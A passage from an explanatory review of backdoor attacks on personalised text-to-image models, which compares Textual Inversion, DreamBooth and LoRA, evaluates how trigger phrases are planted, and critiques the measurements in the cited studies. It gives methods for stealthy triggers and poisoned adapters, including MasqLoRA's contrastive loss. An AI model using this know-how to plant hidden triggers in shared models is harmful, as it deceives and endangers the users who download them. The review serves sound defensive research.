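# Backdoor triggers in personalised image generation models and how regularisation affects them

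## Basics of personalised image models and hidden triggers

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Its training covers dogs in general but not a particular user's dog. To personalise the model, the user fine-tunes it (continues its training) on a few photographs of that dog. The user can then generate pictures of the dog in any setting by including a chosen word or token, called the identifier, in the prompt.

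The same procedure can plant a backdoor. If someone pairs the photographs of the dog with a phrase about cars, the model may learn to draw the dog (the target) whenever a prompt contains that phrase (the trigger), while handling other prompts much as before. Personalisation methods often include regularisation, meaning any training term, data or constraint that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Regularisation can weaken the link between trigger and target, but it can also help hide the backdoor by keeping the model's other outputs looking unchanged.

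### From prompt to picture

Most research on personalisation and its backdoors uses latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Stable Diffusion is the best-known family of these models.

A tokeniser cuts a prompt such as "a photo of a dog on a beach" into words and word fragments and replaces each with its index in a fixed dictionary. Each index points to an embedding, a list of numbers in a look-up table. A text encoder then turns the sequence of embeddings into a sequence of vectors that represent the meaning of the whole prompt.

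The image starts as random noise in a compressed form called a latent. A denoising network, usually a UNet, estimates the noise in the latent, and the sampling procedure removes some of it and repeats. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, a survey by Truong, Dang and Le (2024), gives 1,000 steps as typical for the original procedure. Faster samplers skip many of these steps but lose some quality. At the end, an image decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

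The prompt steers this process through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser. Each one computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

The queries $Q$ come from the denoiser's features of the half-finished image, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text vectors, and $d$ is the dimension of the queries and keys. Each location in the image therefore receives a weighted mixture of the prompt tokens' values. For example, in a region where an animal is forming, "dog" can have a large weight and "beach" almost none.

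Training runs the other way, from finished pictures to noise. An image encoder compresses a training picture $x$ into a latent $z_0$. The procedure mixes in a known amount of noise,

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

and the denoiser has to recover that noise. The noise-prediction loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,\tau(y)\big)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

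Here $\epsilon$ is noise from a standard Gaussian distribution, and $t$ is a time step picked at random between 1 and the last step $T$. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ comes from a schedule and falls towards zero as $t$ grows, so late steps contain almost only noise. The caption is $y$, and $\tau(y)$ is the text encoder's output for it. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ has weights $\theta$. The squared double bars sum the squared errors, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over pictures with their captions, noise samples and time steps.

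The model links words to visual content only because they occur together in training pairs, and this loss does not measure whether a caption accurately describes its image. If the training pairs match pictures of a dog with the word "car", the loss falls as the model learns to draw the dog for "car". This mechanism is enough to create a backdoor through personalisation.

### Teaching a model one dog

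Suppose a user has four to six photographs of one dog and wants an image model to generate new pictures of it. Three methods for this dominate the literature, and they differ in which parameters they train.

Textual Inversion changes the fewest. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), who introduced it in *An Image is Worth One Word*, add a placeholder word $S_*$ to the dictionary and give it an embedding of its own, $v_*$, which starts out as a copy of the embedding for a coarse description such as "dog". They caption the photographs with neutral phrases like "A photo of $S_*$" and search for the embedding that minimises the noise-prediction loss:

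$$v_*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y,\epsilon,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,\tau(y)\big)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

The text encoder and the denoiser stay frozen throughout optimisation, which takes 5,000 steps in the standard setting. A prompt that omits $S_*$ does not use the new embedding, so with the same starting noise it produces exactly the same picture as before. Freezing the model also limits fidelity, because the new embedding can only represent what the model can already draw. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2024), in *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models*, argue that a single token's embedding rarely captures an object's fine details.

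DreamBooth retrains the denoiser instead. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, caption every photograph "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little meaning. They found that ordinary adjectives such as "unique" worked poorly, because training must first separate the word from its existing meaning. Random strings were little better, since a tokeniser may split them into single letters, which also have strong associations. The widely used code from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, uses "sks". About 1,000 training steps are enough, which takes about five minutes on one A100 graphics processor. The original experiments used Google's Imagen, which predicts the clean image rather than the noise, but the losses for these two predictions differ only in how they weight the time steps. On Stable Diffusion the text encoder normally stays frozen. Hugging Face's *DreamBooth*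 guide includes an option to train it as well, and recommends this for faces if there is enough memory.

In a user study by Ruiz and colleagues, participants preferred DreamBooth for likeness to the subject in 68% of judgements and Textual Inversion in 22%. But DreamBooth changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so the plain class prompt "a dog" can start to produce the particular dog the model was fine-tuned on. Ruiz and colleagues call this language drift. They counter it with a prior preservation loss, a regularisation term that trains the model on images of the general class that it generated before fine-tuning.

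One of their smaller experiments resembles a backdoor, though it wasn't designed as one. They fine-tuned Imagen on five subjects with the correct class noun in the caption, a wrong one, or none, and measured how similar the output was to the real photographs using a score called DINO. The correct noun gave 0.744, a wrong noun 0.454 and no noun 0.303. A backpack captioned "can" sometimes came out cylindrical. Captioning a dog as a car creates the same conflict between the word's old meaning and the new pictures, but five subjects are too few to tell which usually prevails.

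LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, began with language models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and train only a correction to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA .$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero and training begins with the unmodified model. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank of 4 means training 8,000 numbers instead of a million. In image models, Hugging Face's training script adds these corrections to the UNet's attention projections, the matrices that produce $Q$, $K$, $V$ and the layer's output. It can also add them to the text encoder.

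LoRA determines which parameters training can change but doesn't dictate the captions or the loss, so users often combine it with DreamBooth's training recipe. The result is a LoRA adapter, a separate file that Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide puts at a few hundred megabytes. A user can load it on top of an unchanged base model, merge it into the model's weights, or subtract it again. This convenience has led many people to share and use each other's adapters. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes the growing number of public modules on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site for sharing image models.

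All three methods need access to the model's weights, so in 2026 fine-tuning is still the way to personalise openly released models such as the Stable Diffusion and FLUX families. Hosted image generators commonly accept reference pictures along with the prompt and do no training for individual users. Open systems can also work this way. The survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) describes FastComposer, which handles several subjects at once without fine-tuning. Because such systems have no training run per user, they avoid the kind of backdoor described here, although someone could still tamper with their original training. Most published backdoor studies used Stable Diffusion 1.5 or its larger successor SDXL, and it is uncertain how well their numerical results apply to newer architectures.

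### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a change made during training that causes a model to produce a chosen target when a chosen trigger appears in the input, and to behave normally otherwise. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2023) showed that the ordinary personalisation procedure can plant a backdoor if the training images don't match their captions. The attacker keeps the same loss but pairs photographs of a backpack with the caption "[V] dog", for example, or photographs of a Chow Chow with "beautiful car". Like ordinary personalisation, the attack needs only a handful of images and minutes of training, and its target can be as specific as one individual animal.

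The loss on the mismatched pairs trains only the first part of the definition, the model's response to the trigger. The second part is that the model still responds to prompts without the trigger as the clean model did, before anyone planted the trigger. Whether it does depends on which weights changed and on any regularisation.

An adversarial prompt can look like a backdoor trigger. Gu (2024), in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*, distinguishes the two attacks by timing, since adversarial attacks alter the input to a finished model, whereas backdoor attacks interfere with its training. Running a suspect prompt through a clean copy of the model, where one exists, is therefore a useful test. If a strange string of words makes the clean model draw a dog too, the prompt exploits a weakness that was already there and does not depend on a planted trigger.

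Protective noise also differs from a backdoor. Artists and photographers can add faint pixel changes to their pictures before posting them, so that anyone who later fine-tunes a model on those pictures gets poor results. This interferes with training, and the mathematics resembles that of adversarial attacks on image classifiers. But the noise is meant to keep a model from learning a subject well, and it doesn't create a secret phrase that triggers a chosen target.

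### Who controls the training

The clearest danger comes from a person who trains a model or adapter and publishes it. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the whole training procedure and uploads the result to an open platform, without knowing what prompts the victims will write. Such an attacker chooses the captions, the number of training steps and the regularisation, and can test the result and retrain before publishing it.

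An attacker who can only poison the training images has much less control. The victim runs the fine-tuning and decides whether to regularise, perhaps by leaving a default switched on. Gu describes this data-only setting as the prevalent assumption in backdoor research on neural networks generally, where attackers try to keep the share of poisoned samples small to escape notice. This is hard in personalisation, because a single planted picture in a set of four to six photographs makes up between a sixth and a quarter of the data, and the user has probably looked at every one. Results from the publisher's setting are therefore weak evidence of what a poisoner could achieve.

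A model's owner may also plant a trigger. To check a suspicious copy, the owner enters the secret phrase, and if the target appears, that is evidence of where the copy came from. Owners can also use a trigger to protect a model by making unauthorised use visible or unrewarding. The training objective can be the same as an attacker's. An owner needs the trigger to survive later fine-tuning by other people and to stay inactive for honest customers, so a regularisation term that helps an attacker may help an owner for the same reason.

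### Measuring success and damage

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts that yield the target. Huang and colleagues generate 100 images from a prompt such as "A photo of a [V] car" and classify them with CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in a shared space. CLIP assigns each image to either the class named in the trigger (car) or the class of the planted object (dog), and the ASR is the number of images classified as dogs divided by 100. If the true rate is 80%, sampling error alone could easily move the result of a 100-image test eight points up or down.

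The choice of judge matters at least as much, and two studies that both report an ASR of 90% may have measured quite different things. A CLIP classifier with two options must label every picture a car or a dog, even a car with fur, and it counts any dog as a success although the attacker wanted one particular dog. A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, can answer a more exact question, but its answer depends on the wording. A third kind of judge compares each output with the target photographs and counts a success when the similarity of their embeddings passes a threshold. The ASR then depends on the threshold, and a sensible one is hard to find. Ruiz and colleagues warn that CLIP's image embeddings are not built to tell apart two different yellow clocks, and they prefer DINO, a vision model whose training encourages it to separate individual objects. Yet real photographs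 of the same subject average only 0.774 on their DINO measure, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject many genuine pairs.

For damage to ordinary output, studies often use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It runs two sets of images through a recognition network called Inception and compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

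Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and a lower FID means that the two sets of images are more alike. Many papers compare generated images with real photographs to test realism. Huang and colleagues instead compare the backdoored model's images with the clean model's to test for change, which suits the question better. They also compared the clean model with itself using a different random seed and got FIDs from about 6 for clocks to 18 for cars, so a score of 17 for a backdoored model on cars is not evidence of damage. FID also depends on the number of images, so values from sets of 100 cannot be compared with values from sets of many thousands.

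The CLIP score, or CLIP-T, is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the image. Small differences in the score can be easy to see in the images. In tests by Ruiz and colleagues, DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion scored 0.305 and Textual Inversion scored 0.255, and 81% of judgements in their user study favoured DreamBooth for matching the prompt, against 12% for Textual Inversion. In a backdoor study, a high score on "a photo of a car" suggests that the model still works normally, while a high score on the same prompt with the trigger added suggests that the model drew a car and the trigger failed.

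Leakage is the appearance of the target, or damage to normal output, on prompts that do not contain the full trigger. If the trigger is "beautiful car" and the target is a dog, then a dog or a misshapen car generated from "a photo of a car" is leakage. FID and the CLIP score detect general damage. To detect the target, a researcher has to repeat the ASR test on parts of the trigger and similar phrases, such as "beautiful house" or "old car". The reliability of a low leakage figure depends on which prompts the researcher tests.

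## Planting a trigger with Textual Inversion or DreamBooth

An attacker can plant a trigger with either Textual Inversion or DreamBooth by training on pictures that don't match their caption. The two backdoors behave differently because the methods change different parts of the model. Huang and colleagues divide personalisation attacks into two families according to which part changes. A new-token attack (their "nouveau-token") adds an entry for the trigger to the model's dictionary and learns an embedding for it, as Textual Inversion does. An existing-token attack ("legacy-token") builds the trigger from entries already in the dictionary and retrains the denoiser, as DreamBooth does.

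### How the two attacks work

Suppose the trigger is "[V] car" and the target is one particular dog. Both attacks minimise the usual noise-prediction loss on photographs of the dog captioned with the trigger. Because Textual Inversion freezes the denoiser and all the old embeddings, the new-token attack cannot affect any prompt that lacks the new token, such as "a photo of a car", even without regularisation.

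In the new-token attack, Huang and colleagues treat the whole phrase "[V] car" as one new token. The tokeniser replaces the phrase with a single index, so the usual embedding for "car" isn't used and the attack doesn't have to overcome that word's meaning. The attack is then ordinary Textual Inversion, except that the phrase names a car while the training images show a particular dog. It succeeds if the frozen denoiser can already generate something close to that dog and the optimisation finds an embedding that produces it.

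Planting a trigger is harder with DreamBooth. The tokeniser splits "[V]" into three single-character tokens, "[", "V" and "]", followed by the ordinary word "car". The text encoder stays frozen, so the vectors for the phrase are fixed and the denoiser has to learn a new response to them. In benign personalisation with the caption "[V] dog", the model already draws a dog, and training only has to link the added characters to whatever distinguishes this dog from others. When a backdoor pairs "[V] car" with pictures of a dog, training has to work against the word "car", which still steers the denoiser towards cars.

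Huang and colleagues argue that the phrase must then represent both the general idea of a car and the specific dog. The model becomes "confused", in their word, and sometimes draws a car and sometimes the dog, so the trigger works only some of the time. The outcome can change with the starting noise.

They reason that fine-tuning "should try not to affect the normal concept", but the noise-prediction loss on the mismatched pairs has no term that rewards the model for still drawing cars. Without a prior preservation loss, the old meaning of "car" survives only because training starts from the clean model's weights and stops after a few hundred steps. Longer training would probably make the trigger more reliable but also do more damage to plain car prompts, since the frozen text encoder gives "a [V] car" and "a car" similar vectors.

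### Which phrases work as triggers

Huang and colleagues tried several kinds of identifier with Textual Inversion, inserting each phrase into the prompt "a photo of a … on a road".

They first trained "[V]" alone to represent a particular drinks can. Prompts with "[V]" or "[V] can" produced that can, "[V] car" produced cars with a texture like the can's, and prompts with plain "can" or "car" produced normal pictures. Because "[V]" is its own dictionary entry in this test, the prompt "[V] car" also contains the ordinary embedding for "car", and the two embeddings compete as they do in DreamBooth. A user who tried such a combination might notice that something was wrong with the model.

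Next they taught the phrase "[V] dog" to stand for the can. The full phrase produced the can, while "dog" and "can" kept their normal meanings. "[V] can" did not produce the target can, although it contains half of the trigger and names the right kind of object. This would be expected if the dictionary holds "[V] dog" as a single entry, because a prompt with "[V] can" doesn't contain that entry and the learned embedding is never used.

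The last test used only ordinary words. After training on photographs of a dog, "beautiful car" produced the dog, while "beautiful", "car" and "dog" each worked normally alone. Huang and colleagues consider this kind of trigger stealthier because the prompt contains no unusual characters. However, many people will type "beautiful car" without knowing about the backdoor, and someone who sees the target may report it. Hardly anyone will type "[V] car" unless they already know the phrase, so it is better for an owner who wants a private way to recognise a model.

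A single existing word such as "car" cannot serve as a trigger, because this method adds new dictionary entries and does not redefine old ones. Huang and colleagues also excluded phrases like "dog [V]" as unnatural, and they tested objects but not artistic styles, partly because objects are easier to evaluate. They compared the identifiers using sample pictures and did not measure a success rate for each, so their preference for phrases over single tokens is plausible but rests on a handful of examples.

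### How often the triggers worked

For the main experiment, Huang and colleagues used two triggers, "[V] car" and "[V] fridge", and five target objects: a backpack, a can, a clock, a bowl of berries and a dog. They trained on four to six photographs of each object, all released with DreamBooth. Testing every trigger and target with both methods gave 20 combinations. For each combination, they generated 100 images from a single prompt, "A photo of a [V] car" or "A photo of a [V] fridge", and ran their two-option CLIP test on them. The table gives the resulting ASRs.

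| Target | Textual Inversion, "[V] car" | Textual Inversion, "[V] fridge" | DreamBooth, "[V] car" | DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 99% | 100% | 85% | 89% |
| Can | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Clock | 100% | 100% | 74% | 98% |
| Berry bowl | 99% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| Dog | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

Textual Inversion almost never failed. DreamBooth averaged 76% with "[V] car" and 97% with "[V] fridge". With a sample of 100 images, a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of two or three per cent, and the 44% for the berry bowl could be off by ten points either way. This sampling error is far too small to explain the gap between the methods on "[V] car", where four of the five targets did clearly worse with DreamBooth. But Huang and colleagues report one figure per combination, with no spread over repeated training runs, so we don't know how much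 results would vary between runs with the same settings.

They conclude that the new-token attack is better. However, several features of the experiment favour Textual Inversion, which weakens it as a general comparison of the methods.

The CLIP test accepts any dog, so it cannot detect Textual Inversion's known weakness at reproducing the individual subject. If the test had compared each output with the training photographs, the new-token attack would probably have scored lower and the gap might have narrowed.

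The amount of training also differed: Textual Inversion ran for 2,000 steps with four images per step, or 8,000 image presentations, while DreamBooth ran for 300 steps with two images per step, or 600 presentations. DreamBooth changes far more parameters at each step, so equal numbers would not have made the test fair. But 300 steps is less than a third of the roughly 1,000 that Ruiz and colleagues used for non-malicious personalisation, and a shorter run makes the model more likely to keep the old meaning of "car".

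The choice of identifier may also have weakened the DreamBooth attack. If Huang and colleagues used the literal characters "[V]", which the tokeniser splits up, they chose the kind of identifier that DreamBooth's inventors advise against.

Huang and colleagues also compare their 99.3% success rate for the new-token attack with 69.4% for BadT2I, an earlier attack that fine-tunes the model on hundreds of pairs. They do not describe a common set of prompts and targets for the two figures, so the difference is hard to interpret.

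### Why the noun matters

With DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" did better than "[V] car" for every target. The difference was 56 points for the berry bowl, 24 for the clock and 23 for the dog, all well beyond sampling error. The differences for the backpack (four points) and the can (one point) could be chance. With Textual Inversion the noun made no appreciable difference, which is expected if the whole phrase is a single new entry and the ordinary word "car" never reaches the text encoder.

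Huang and colleagues report the difference between the nouns without explaining it. The most natural explanation is that the clean model has a stronger association with "car" than with "fridge", so the same 300 steps displace less of it. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) later made a similar argument in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They argue that common words are difficult triggers because the model was trained on so many matching pictures, and that redirecting a word like "cat" takes substantial effort. "Car" probably appears in more web image captions than "fridge". Huang and colleagues' measurements also give weak support for a stronger association with "car", since CLIP recognised all of the clean model's plain car pictures but only 94% of its fridge pictures.

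The strength of the noun cannot fully explain the results, because the targets differed widely under the same noun. With "[V] car", the can reached 99% and the berry bowl 44%. A can with a bold printed label may be easier to learn in a few hundred steps than a bowl of fruit. The number of training photographs, which ranged from four to six, may also have contributed. Five targets and two nouns are too few to separate these possibilities.

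The test also changes with the noun. CLIP classifies each image for "[V] car" as a car or a bowl, and each image for "[V] fridge" as a fridge or a bowl. A kitchen scene could easily contain both a fridge and a bowl, so some pictures that count as successes for "[V] fridge" may show a fridge with food in it. A simple control would be to run the clean model on the same two prompts and count how often CLIP classifies the image as a bowl. If the count were close to zero for both, the noun's effect would have to come from training.

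An ASR for an existing-token attack applies to only one combination of noun and target. Testing only "[V] fridge" would make DreamBooth look almost as reliable as Textual Inversion at planting triggers, but with "[V] car" and the berry bowl, DreamBooth fails more often than it works.

### Whether the DreamBooth runs used prior preservation

DreamBooth as Ruiz and colleagues designed it includes the prior preservation loss, but many implementations make it optional. It matters a great deal whether Huang and colleagues used it. With the loss on and "a photo of a car" as the class prompt, the model would have trained on car images generated by the clean model while it learned to draw a dog for "[V] car". This would have protected the ordinary meaning of "car" and might have lowered the ASR. Without the loss, no part of the training would have protected that meaning.

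Huang and colleagues do not answer the question directly. They say they used the default setting in Hugging Face, and they list the learning rate, number of steps and batch size but mention neither a set of class images nor a weight for the prior term. Their code page, *Personalization based backdoor*, names two Hugging Face notebooks as the basis for the experiments and describes mismatched pairs of text and images as the only required input.

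Hugging Face's defaults suggest that the prior preservation term was off. The *Diffusers documentation* lists prior preservation as an option that the user adds to the training command. In *train dreambooth*, a public copy of one version of the script, the option is off by default, and the term has a weight of 1.0 when a user turns it on. However, a notebook can override a script's defaults, so the notebook may have turned the term on.

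The results also suggest that the DreamBooth attacks did not train on the clean model's pictures of cars and fridges. After the attacks, CLIP recognised a car in only 21% of the pictures from plain car prompts on average, and a fridge in only 6% of those from plain fridge prompts. Such large drops would be surprising if the models had also trained on the clean model's pictures of these objects. They would still be possible if the class prompt had named something else, such as the target's class. Huang and colleagues' separate test with a mixture of dog and car pictures does not help answer this question, because they put both kinds under the trigger's own caption and not under a class prompt.

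The DreamBooth runs were therefore probably unregularised, but the evidence is not conclusive. This uncertainty limits what we can conclude from comparing the two families. Huang and colleagues judge the existing-token attack unsuitable because it is unreliable and damages normal output. If prior preservation was off, they tested DreamBooth without the safeguard its inventors included to prevent this kind of damage. If it was on, the safeguard failed badly, which would itself be an important finding. Repeating the experiment with prior preservation on and off, and everything else equal, would resolve the question.

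### The altered vocabulary

For a new-token trigger, the attacker has to distribute both a new entry in the tokeniser's dictionary and a matching embedding. If a user downloads only the denoiser and combines it with the original tokeniser and text encoder, "beautiful car" is treated as two ordinary words and the model draws a beautiful car. An existing-token trigger needs no new entry or embedding, because DreamBooth stores it in the denoiser's weights.

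The extra dictionary entry is also evidence of tampering. Huang and colleagues suggest searching the dictionary for added tokens as a defence, but expect this to be difficult because it has tens of thousands of entries and the victim doesn't know which are new. This seems too pessimistic when the original model is public, since comparing the two dictionaries would reveal every addition. An addition proves little by itself, because legitimate uses of Textual Inversion also create new entries, but these usually have made-up names. A common phrase such as "beautiful car" stored as a single token would be hard to explain innocently. Someone who uses the model through a website can't make this comparison because they never see its files, and Huang and colleagues reasonably consider that user much worse off.

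### Newer models and broader tests

Dai and colleagues object that the personalisation attack depends on particular model designs, that an attacker has to construct a new trigger for each model, and that the target must belong to a specific class such as "dog" or "car". The first two objections apply well to Textual Inversion, since a learned embedding works only with the text encoder it was optimised for. They apply less well to DreamBooth, which was first used on Google's Imagen and also works on Stable Diffusion. The third objection applies more to the evaluation than to the attack, because CLIP needs class names to score the images but the training pictures can show any individual object.

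Newer models complicate the new-token attack. Stable Diffusion 3 combines three text encoders, two from the CLIP family and one called T5-XXL, according to *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), which studies backdoors in such models. If an attacker added "beautiful car" to the dictionary of only one encoder, the other two would still process it as ordinary words. The denoiser would then receive one signal for the dog and two for a car, and the attack would lose its main advantage, which is that it doesn't compete with the phrase's old meaning. Adding the phrase to all three dictionaries would restore the advantage in principle, but the attacker would need three learned embeddings that work together. Huang and colleagues got their near-perfect scores on a model with one text encoder, so those results don't show whether this would work.

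Dai and colleagues propose a different way to deal with the conflict between a word and its target. They make small changes to the target pictures, too faint for people to notice, so that CLIP places them closer to the triggering prompt, and then fine-tune the model on the altered pairs. They report success rates above 90% with ten samples on several models. Their example targets include a chessboard pattern and a solid colour, which the model only has to reproduce. In Huang and colleagues' attack, the model has to place the target dog in new scenes, so the two attacks' success rates are not directly comparable.

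Later researchers have also tested triggers on a wider range of prompts. Huang and colleagues' success rates come from one short sentence per trigger, although their sample pictures show the trigger in other settings. *PEPPER* (2025), a study of defences, tests backdoors made with Textual Inversion on the template "a photo of" followed by the trigger, and on 100 longer captions from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. The longer captions are a harder and more realistic test because the trigger has to dominate a picture that may also contain other objects and people. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the personalisation attack as one of six baselines. It measures damage to normal output on 5,000 captions, whereas Huang and colleagues used seven object categories. It also reports a false trigger rate, the probability that an incomplete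 trigger activates the backdoor.

A backdoor in the denoiser may not have to damage normal output as much as Huang and colleagues' results imply. *BadBlocks* (2025) plants triggers by training only a few blocks of the denoiser. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 this worsened FID by 4.3%, compared with 73.4% for a method that trains the UNet with the same share of poisoned data. This suggests that the damage depends on how much of the denoiser the attacker retrains. However, the comparison did not use Huang and colleagues' DreamBooth models, so we don't know how much of the damage to those models could have been avoided by training fewer weights.

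## Planting a trigger in a LoRA adapter

Someone who backdoors a model with DreamBooth has to share the whole retrained denoiser. A LoRA adapter is a much smaller file, often between 2 and 200 megabytes, according to *Customization under Fire* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a case study by the cloud company Runpod, which found that Civitai trained 868,069 adapters a month. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Hugging Face examined 10,000 image-generation checkpoints in June 2026 and that more than 70% were LoRA-based.

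An adapter leaves the base model's files unchanged, so a user who compares them with the official release will find no differences. The trigger works only while the adapter is loaded. Few people will download an adapter unless it does something useful, such as drawing a popular car well, so the attacker has to teach it both the advertised subject and the trigger. Huang and colleagues' main experiments did not have this problem because their training pictures showed only the target.

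### Why ordinary poisoned training failed

In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed MasqLoRA, an attack that plants a trigger in a LoRA adapter. In their main example, a model with the adapter generates a car for "a photo of a car" but a cat for "a photo of a cool car". They repeated the experiment with a dog or a plane in place of the cat. In each training set, 70% of the pairs were benign, such as a picture of a Lamborghini captioned "car", and 30% were poisoned, such as a picture of a cat captioned "cool car". The adapters changed both the denoiser and the text encoder.

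As a baseline, Lyu and colleagues trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on the same kind of mixture with the standard noise-prediction loss. For each target, they generated 5,000 images from the triggered prompt and classified them with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal model from Google. The average ASR was only 5.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL. Each average covers 15,000 triggered images, so sampling error is well under one percentage point. But all the images came from a single prompt, and they don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

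The poisoned adapter performed its advertised function almost as well as one trained without poisoned pictures, but the training barely planted the trigger. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the CLIP score (multiplied by 100) for the plain car prompt was 32.26, compared with 32.36 for the clean adapter.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call semantic conflict. The text encoder gives "car" and "cool car" similar vectors, but the attack requires completely different pictures for them, so the benign and poisoned pairs push the same weights in opposing directions. Lyu and colleagues argue that LoRA worsens the conflict because a low-rank update acts like a low-pass filter, which lets gradual changes through and suppresses abrupt ones. The update can easily shift the model's response to a whole region of similar prompts, but it cannot easily change the response to one prompt without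 affecting similar prompts.

### Low rank or benign pictures?

Low rank counts as regularisation because it limits how far the adapter can move the model from its earlier behaviour. The benign pictures are also regularisation because they keep training the model to draw a car for "car", much as DreamBooth's prior preservation loss does with pictures that the clean model generated. The baseline combined both, so its failure doesn't show which was responsible.

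A simplified calculation casts doubt on the low-pass explanation. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the text vectors for "car" and "cool car" at one layer. A rank-one update has the form $\Delta W=ba^{\top}$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. If the two text vectors are not parallel, we can choose $a$ so that

$$a^{\top}h_1=0,\qquad a^{\top}h_2=1 .$$

The update then leaves the layer's output for "car" unchanged and adds $b$ to its output for "cool car". The closer together the two vectors are, the larger $a$ has to be, but no matrix, even one of full rank, can make the same change for these two fixed inputs with smaller weights. Low rank therefore does not by itself prevent an abrupt change between two neighbouring prompts, though it may still matter in a real adapter, which has to handle many prompts, layers and noise levels.

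Training does tend to spread a change to similar prompts, and Liu and Zhang give a derivation that helps explain why. They consider the matrices that produce the keys and values in cross-attention. Each training picture changes such a matrix by an error signal $\delta_i$ multiplied by the text vector. After $n$ pictures with the trigger in their captions, the change in the layer's response to a word with vector $h$ is roughly

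$$\Delta W\,h\approx-\eta\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\right)\bar h_t^{\top}h .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar h_t$ is the trigger's average text vector. The more similar a word's vector is to the trigger's, the more the response to that word changes. This agrees with Liu and Zhang's finding that most fragments and close neighbours of a trigger can also activate the backdoor. The derivation treats $\Delta W$ as if training adjusted it directly and doesn't use its rank, so the same spreading should occur when fine-tuning the full weights.

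The derivation also suggests how the benign pictures could stop the trigger from working. Training on cats captioned "cool car" also moves the response to "car" towards cats. This increases the errors on the benign pairs, and correcting them moves the responses to both captions back towards cars. There are seven benign pairs for every three poisoned ones, so the pull towards cars is stronger. Lyu and colleagues predict unstable training and "highly stochastic" images, but a success rate near 5% seems more like the result of the benign pictures consistently outweighing the poisoned ones.

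Other experiments show that rank can matter, though they don't separate its effect from that of the benign pictures either. Chen and colleagues tested ordinary poisoned training on 50 pictures with a poisoning ratio of 20%, and the adapter never produced the target, a printed web link. They also tried a LoRA version of the existing-token attack, meant to add a sports brand's logo. The logo appeared in 3.2% of images, no more often than with a benign adapter (4%).

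Chen and colleagues' own attack adds extra loss terms and a procedure that makes the trigger less sensitive to small weight changes. Its ASR for the web link rose from near zero at rank 4 to over 95% at rank 32. This is good evidence that too low a rank can block a trigger when the adapter must also preserve a benign function. But readable text requires fine detail, so learning to produce it may take more capacity than learning to produce a cat, which the base model can already draw. Rank 32 is also still a low-rank update, so the result doesn't imply that LoRA is generally unsuitable for planting triggers.

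Lyu and colleagues do not report training a LoRA adapter on the cat pictures without the car pictures, or training the full weights on their mixture of cars and cats. Chen and colleagues' comparisons also include benign data, so they don't isolate its effect. Four runs would separate the effect of low-rank training from that of the benign pictures: low-rank and full fine-tuning, each with and without the benign pictures, at the same number of poisoned examples and training steps. Until someone does these runs, the 5.4% is evidence against ordinary training on this mixture, not against LoRA backdoors in general.

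### Moving the trigger's text embedding

MasqLoRA avoids much of the conflict by changing the text encoder's output for the trigger. If "cool car" has nearly the same embedding as "cat", the denoiser can generate a cat as it normally would. Textual Inversion has a similar advantage because it gives the trigger a new dictionary entry, but MasqLoRA leaves the dictionary unchanged and stores the new meaning in the adapter's weights.

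The attack adds a contrastive loss, which draws some embeddings together and pushes others apart:

$$L_{\text{con}}=\mathbb{E}\left[(1-s_p)^2+(1+s_n)^2\right].$$

$s_p$ is the cosine similarity between the trigger's embedding and the clean encoder's embedding of the target, "cat", and $s_n$ is the trigger's similarity to the clean encoder's embedding of "car". A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. The loss therefore pulls the trigger towards "cat" and pushes it away from "car". It can't fully achieve both unless the clean embeddings of "cat" and "car" are opposite, so training ends in a compromise.

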